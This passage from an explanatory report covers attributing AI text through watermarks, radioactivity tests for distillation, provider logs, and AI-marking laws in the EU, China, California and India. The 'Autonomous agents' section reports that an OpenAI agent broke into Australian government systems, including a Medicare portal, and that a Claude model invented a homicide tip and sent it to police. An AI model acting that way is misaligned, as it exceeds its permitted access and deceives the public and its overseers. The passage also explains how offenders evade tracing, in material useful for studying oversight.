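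A time zone is not very sensitive by itself, and Anthropic could have disclosed that it collected it without revealing which characters encoded it. Even that disclosure might have led resellers to look for the marker and rewrite the date line. The marker was also weak evidence, because a traveller from Shanghai may never change their laptop's clock and anyone can choose a different time zone. The marker and an unfamiliar gateway together could give Anthropic a reason to examine an account, but not enough evidence to identify the person using it.

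### Copied models

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Request metadata that led to particular researchers, shared payment methods and coordinated timing |
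| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Request metadata, technical infrastructure and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic also used internet addresses and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. The content of the prompts helped to distinguish distillation from ordinary use. An ordinary user might ask for a careful piece of reasoning, but thousands of similar requests from coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

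Anthropic competes with the three companies, and outsiders can't check its conclusions because it did not publish the metadata. The records also show only who collected the answers. An investigator would need evidence from a company's model itself to establish that it was trained on them. A classifier might find some patterns typical of Claude in the model's output, but those patterns could have come from AI text on the open web.

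A watermark offers a more precise test. Sander and colleagues list distillation by malicious actors among the misuses that watermarking can help prevent. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports the supporting experiments. "Radioactive" means that watermarked text leaves a detectable trace in a model trained on it.

The trace exists because a key repeatedly favours the same words. Suppose the key puts "grey" on the green list whenever the preceding words are "cold and". In marked text, "grey" will follow those words more often than it otherwise would. A model trained on the text learns this preference like any other pattern. The model doesn't have the key, and no watermarking program controls its choices, but it still writes slightly more green words than chance would predict.

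The original provider can test for this:

1. It collects text from the suspected model. If the model's weights are public, it can instead show the model marked text and record the word it predicts at each position.
2. It uses the key to check whether each word is green. It counts each combination of preceding words and next word only once, so that a repeated phrase doesn't exaggerate the result.
3. It compares the share of green words with the share expected by chance.

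Suppose half the vocabulary is green and training has raised the share of green words in a model's output from 50% to only 51%. By the earlier formula for green lists, the z-score for n counted tokens is 0.02·√n. A false-positive rate of one in 100,000 requires a z-score of 4.26, which takes about 45,000 tokens to reach. A forum post is far too short for this, but a model can produce as much text as the investigator needs.

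In the 2024 experiments, the researchers trained one Llama model on watermarked answers from another. With access to the trained model's weights, they could detect traces of the watermark even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. A model not trained on watermarked text would give such a strong result less than once in 100,000 tests. The three companies Anthropic accused have all released models with public weights, so the stronger version of the test, which requires access to the weights, could be run on those models.

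The size of the trace depends partly on how many preceding tokens the watermark uses, because a model learns a preference most easily when it sees the same preceding words many times. As illustrated, Meta's TextSeal2 uses the last three tokens, and any particular group of three recurs less often than a single token. Using fewer tokens should leave a clearer trace but also make the pattern easier for outsiders to learn, as Aremu and colleagues' classifier did with a watermark that used only one.

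Moonshot and MiniMax also collected many coding answers, which carry less watermark because there is less choice of words. If all customers share a watermark key, a trace shows that a model learned from Claude's text, but not who collected it or whether they broke any rules, because the developer might have used web pages that contained Claude's writing. A separate key for each account could point to the accounts involved, but a campaign spread over 24,000 accounts would split the trace into 24,000 much weaker ones.

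### Autonomous agents

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to four Australian government systems, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent made the server run instructions sent through a public reporting page, without a private account or password, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files.

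OpenAI discovered this only in mid-August, while reviewing its earlier training and evaluation runs. It had begun the review after its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in a separate case it disclosed in July. On 10 September, 84 days after the access, OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. Staff read the email the next day but did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

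Services Australia could have worked out some of this on its own. Web servers normally record the time of each request, the internet address it came from and the page requested. If the agency had noticed the access, it could have used these records to find out how the agent got in and which files it took. The address might have led to OpenAI, or only to a company that rents out servers.

The agency would have had much more trouble showing that a language model was responsible. Computer commands are short and leave little choice of wording, so they give a watermark detector or classifier little evidence. Even a conclusive match with an OpenAI model would not have shown whether a customer had sent the agent or OpenAI was running it in a test.

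Chocron and colleagues' method might have helped if the agency had planted a unique string on its pages in advance. But the agency would still have needed to detect the access and then know which provider to ask.

In the influence cases, OpenAI was investigating its customers, but here it held the evidence of its own agent's conduct, and the government depended on the company to disclose it. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and that the company now accepts it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

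During a test, one of Anthropic's Claude models invented a tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted it to Philadelphia police through a form. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A watermark detector could have examined the text, but a tip may be too short to test reliably. A match would also have been weak evidence that the tip was fake, because a real witness might use Claude to write one.

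Outsiders can sometimes read an agent's history without the provider's help. Researchers looking into an attack on South Korean banks found Claude Code session histories in directories the attacker had left open, according to a report summarised by Bot Mutiny. These files can show an agent's work in far more detail than the traces it leaves on a victim's server.

Even a complete history may not explain why an agent acted as it did. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI evaluated its Astra model, it found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning could reveal about potential misbehaviour. OpenAI has promised a framework for reporting incidents in training, testing and use, but some safety researchers doubt that a voluntary one will be enough.

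### Open models and several providers

A capable offender can avoid much of this tracing by running an open model privately, or by dividing the work among several providers so that none of them sees the whole operation.

Some groups already do this. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that used other companies' tools to make videos, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the operation used ChatGPT to write the prompts for them. A Chinese operation with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts ran AI models on its own computers, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Details Chinese State-Linked AI Operation Targeting Dissidents and Foreign Officials*.

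But OpenAI learned of that Chinese operation through an ordinary account. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) explains that a user associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about the work. Running the other models privately didn't keep the operation hidden once someone had pasted a description of it into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar mistake by users who asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed their own security precautions.

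Fraudsters also use ordinary accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a real case of the romance scam that Cohen and colleagues imagined. A network posing as a dating agency targeted young men in Indonesia, using both an automated chatbot and prompts that people typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the network's accounts.

OpenAI says it has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, so many groups, including some with state links, still find commercial chatbots convenient enough to risk using them. The count can't show what share of offenders do so, because a group that used only private models would never appear in OpenAI's logs. Tracing is least likely to work against disciplined groups whose work an open model can do well enough, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

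It is much weaker for distillation, because anyone who wants to copy Claude needs answers from Claude. They can get those through resellers or false accounts, but the requests still reach a service that can record them.

Dividing work among providers hides a group less effectively when the providers share information, because a provider can then recognise the group from a small part of its work. Anthropic used other companies' observations to attribute some of the distillation campaigns, and OpenAI used Anthropic's reporting to connect one group's activity across providers.

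But finding the accounts doesn't necessarily stop the group. OpenAI exposed "Stop News" in October 2024, and a year later it was banning more of the operation's accounts.

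## What the law requires a mark to record

Laws in the European Union, China, California and India now require marks on some AI output. How much a mark helps with tracing depends on whether it identifies the provider, the individual output or the user. None of the four laws requires it to identify the user. China, California and India require a number for each output, but not in pasted text, so the clinic post could lawfully appear on the forum without one.

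### The European Union

Article 50(2) of the AI Act covers text as well as images, audio and video. Providers must ensure that their systems' outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The mark only has to show that a machine produced or altered the text.

New systems have had to mark their text since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to start, an extension that the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) traces to a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus.

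The practical details are in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. The Commission has judged the Code adequate (European Commission, 2026). By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed it, 103 of them for the section on providers. Wilson Sonsini advises that following the Code creates a presumption of compliance with the Act. The presumption isn't conclusive, and a company that chooses another method must show that its method is good enough.

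*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) treats text differently depending on whether it is in a file. "Free-form text", a bare string of characters such as a chatbot's reply or a forum post, can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Providers must add one if the text is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

The experts chose 200 tokens because current methods achieve "at least a basic level of reliability" at that length, and they expect the threshold to fall. They don't say what detection rate counts as basic, and they set no maximum false-positive rate. In the tests described earlier, detection of SynthID-Text at 200 tokens ranged from 39% to 89%, and it is unclear whether 39% would be acceptable. The clinic post, at about 400 tokens, is long enough to need a mark, but an accusation half as long could fall below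 the threshold.

Text in a file such as a PDF or a Word document, called "containerised text", needs both a watermark and metadata that records whether AI generated or altered the content. The provider must sign the metadata digitally and, where possible, add the time. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage providers to include the name of the company and the AI system, and allow them to add the model version. Even if a provider leaves its name out, the signature will usually reveal it, because a signature lets others verify who signed.

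The Code advises providers to add these details "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". If personal information is strictly necessary, or the user asks for it, the provider should preferably keep it in a separate field, and data-protection law applies.

This advice is about metadata. The Code has no similar advice about watermarks, so it doesn't expressly forbid hiding an account number in the choice of words. But it requires detectors to report any additional information the watermark contains. Read literally, this rule would reveal the account number to everyone allowed to use the detector, which would be hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement that detection comply with privacy law. A provider could avoid this conflict by giving each account its own key, because the watermark would then contain no message to report.

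### Optional logs and shared detectors

The first draft of the Code required providers to use fingerprinting or logging "where necessary", according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The final version makes both optional. "Fingerprinting" here means storing a condensed description of each output, which can still match the output after some changes, and does not refer to a model's writing habits.

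Bontcheva and colleagues suggest that logging may suit text. A provider that adopts it under the Code must:

- store only outputs,
- let users see the logging policy and control what it stores and for how long,
- delete the stored outputs once they have served their purpose.

The Code doesn't require anyone to keep prompts. The clinic's lawyer could use a log of this kind to check whether a model had produced the post, but the log wouldn't need to record which account requested it. Chat histories could lead to the account, but they are separate records that providers keep for other reasons.

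The Code also lets providers restrict their text detectors to verified experts, but only until more reliable methods become standard. People with access can download a signed record of a result, which includes the time and a hash (a short code calculated from the submitted text). The record would help the lawyer prove later which text the detector examined and what it found.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They could adopt a common way to send a text to the right detector, share a detector among several companies, or use a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that shows which detector to use. A signpost would usually let any reader identify the company the text came from, even though the Act doesn't require the mark to name it. Seven bits are enough for a signpost to distinguish all 103 signatories of the provider section, compared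 with 28 for the ChatGPT users counted earlier.

The Act connects some published text to a responsible person, but not through the hidden mark. Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses AI to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that they used AI. They are exempt if a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. Freshfields explains that signatories who rely on this exemption must identify whoever holds that responsibility. They don't have to record each review.

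### China

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Four bodies issued them, including the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security (Mok, 2025, *Measures for Labeling Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*).

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require visible labels for readers and hidden ones for software. Under Article 5, the hidden label must contain the provider's name or code, a content number, and a description of the content's attributes. These details identify the company and the individual output, but the article does not require the user's name.

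The measures cover text, as the law firm DS Avocats notes, but the hidden label goes in a file's metadata. The accompanying national standard defines metadata as descriptive data embedded in a file, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. A document exported from a chatbot would therefore lose its label if someone pasted a paragraph from it into a forum. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them, according to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*.

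Plain text can still carry a visible label, and a service that lets users download, copy or export content must include one in the file. The measures forbid malicious removal of labels, but anyone can delete a line of text before posting. If the clinic's accuser had used a Chinese chatbot and deleted the label, the post might contain no mark.

Chinese law goes further in the records it requires providers to keep. Conventus Law noted in 2024 that the draft measures included a duty to maintain logs. Under Article 9 of the final measures, a provider may supply content without a visible label if a user asks for it, but must first make the user responsible for labelling it and must keep logs that include the recipient's details for at least six months. Separate rules on "deep synthesis", in force since 2023, require providers to verify users' real identities before letting them publish. A content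 number from a Chinese file could therefore lead to a verified name, although the number itself doesn't contain one.

### California and India

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, took effect on 2 August 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes a further amendment, SB 1000, which became law on 30 September and applied immediately. The amendment removed a threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act now covers small providers too.

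The Act's marking rules do not cover text. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) noted this in August, and the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026) keeps the limit. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), which analyzes an earlier version of the bill, describes harms that mostly involve fake images, voices and video, which may explain why the rules leave out text.

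The hidden disclosure required for images, video and audio is more detailed than anything in Article 50(2). As far as technically feasible, it must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. It must also show whether the system created or altered the content. The requirement does not cover text, such as an essay from ChatGPT.

The Act also limits what the provider's free checking tool may reveal. The original version, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), barred the tool from showing "personal provenance data" and barred the provider from retaining such data from files that people submitted. The term meant either personal information or unique information about a device, system or service that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user.

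SB 1000 dropped the term but kept much of the protection. The checking tool may not show personal information unless the person concerned has expressly agreed, after a warning that nobody can remove the information from copies already in circulation. A provider also may not use personal information from a submitted file beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the Act. This appears to prevent the provider from using the tool to identify the customers who made the pictures that strangers submit.

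India's amended IT rules, in force since 20 February 2026, also require a unique identifier. Services that create synthetic media must, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata that identifies the computer system used to make it. The rules define synthetic content as audio, visual or audio-visual, so this requirement doesn't cover text.

| | EU | China | California | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
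| In force | 2 August 2026; older systems from 2 December | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026; amended 30 September | 20 February 2026 |
| Hidden mark in plain text | Yes, above 200 tokens under the Code | No; watermarks encouraged | No | No |
| Must identify the provider | No; encouraged in file metadata | Yes, in files | Yes, in images, video and audio | Must identify the system used |
| Must number the output | No | Yes, in files | Yes, in images, video and audio | Yes, in audio and visual media |
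| Must identify the user | No | No, but providers keep logs | No | No |

### From an output number to an account

Suppose a chatbot exports a letter as a PDF and puts a random number, 90417, in the metadata. The number itself contains no information about the user. But if the provider's log links 90417 to an account, anyone with both the file and the log can find the account and then look up the name and payment details that go with it.

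This is easier than searching for the wording. Even if someone rewrote every sentence of the letter, the number would still lead to the same account as long as the metadata survived. But the match would then prove less, because the account holder might never have asked for the new wording. A digital signature that covers the content would reveal the change.

A precise time can identify an output almost as well as an output number. If a provider produced a billion outputs a day, spread evenly, a time recorded to the second would narrow the search to about 11,600 outputs. A time recorded to the millisecond would leave about 12, and one recorded to the microsecond would usually leave only the right one. The provider could then compare the file's text with the remaining candidates. An EU file can therefore be fairly easy to trace even without an output number, if the log still exists.

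Fitting an output number into plain text would be much harder. A service that produces a billion outputs a day would need 42-bit numbers to give each output its own number for ten years. The multi-bit watermarks described earlier carried at most 32 bits in 200 tokens. The laws that require unique identifiers avoid this problem by having them placed in files or by not covering text.

An output number also reveals less than an account number. Anyone able to read the mark could use an account number to link one user's texts, but if each output gets a new random number, only someone with the log can link them.

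### What data-protection law says about such numbers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as information about a person who can be identified "directly or indirectly", including through an identification number. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. The number 90417 is therefore personal data for a provider whose log connects it to a customer's account. The GDPR calls replacing a name with a number "pseudonymisation", and the data remain personal for whoever can reverse it.

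Whether data are personal for other people depends on what those people can find out. In *Breyer v Germany* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that internet addresses that change from one connection to the next can be personal data for a website operator with legal means of getting the internet provider to help identify the visitor. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court confirmed that pseudonymised data aren't automatically personal for every recipient.

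A forum reader who finds 90417 in a file and has no way to consult the log probably doesn't hold personal data. A lawyer who finds the same number might hold personal data, even before going to court, if they could realistically get an order to disclose the log and trace the number to an account.

California's Act requires a unique identifier in every covered picture. It also requires the checking tool to show "system provenance data", which must not be reasonably capable of being associated with a particular user. If the provider keeps no record linking identifiers to accounts, the tool can show the identifier without difficulty. If the provider does keep such a record, the identifier may count as personal information, because California's privacy law includes information that someone could reasonably link to a consumer. The provider would then still have to embed the identifier, but might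 need the user's consent before the tool could display it.

The GDPR also limits the personal data in a mark to what is necessary for a stated purpose. A provider can't easily justify including an account number under Article 50(2), since a mark can comply without one. A provider that wanted account numbers to investigate fraud would need to justify them separately and show that its ordinary logs were not enough. A watermark raises the same issue if it uses a separate key for each account instead of one key for all customers.

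Users can ask a provider to erase personal data in some circumstances, but the provider can erase only what it holds. If it deletes the log row that links 90417 to an account, the number remains in every copy of the letter but can no longer be traced to the account, unless someone else has kept a copy of the log.
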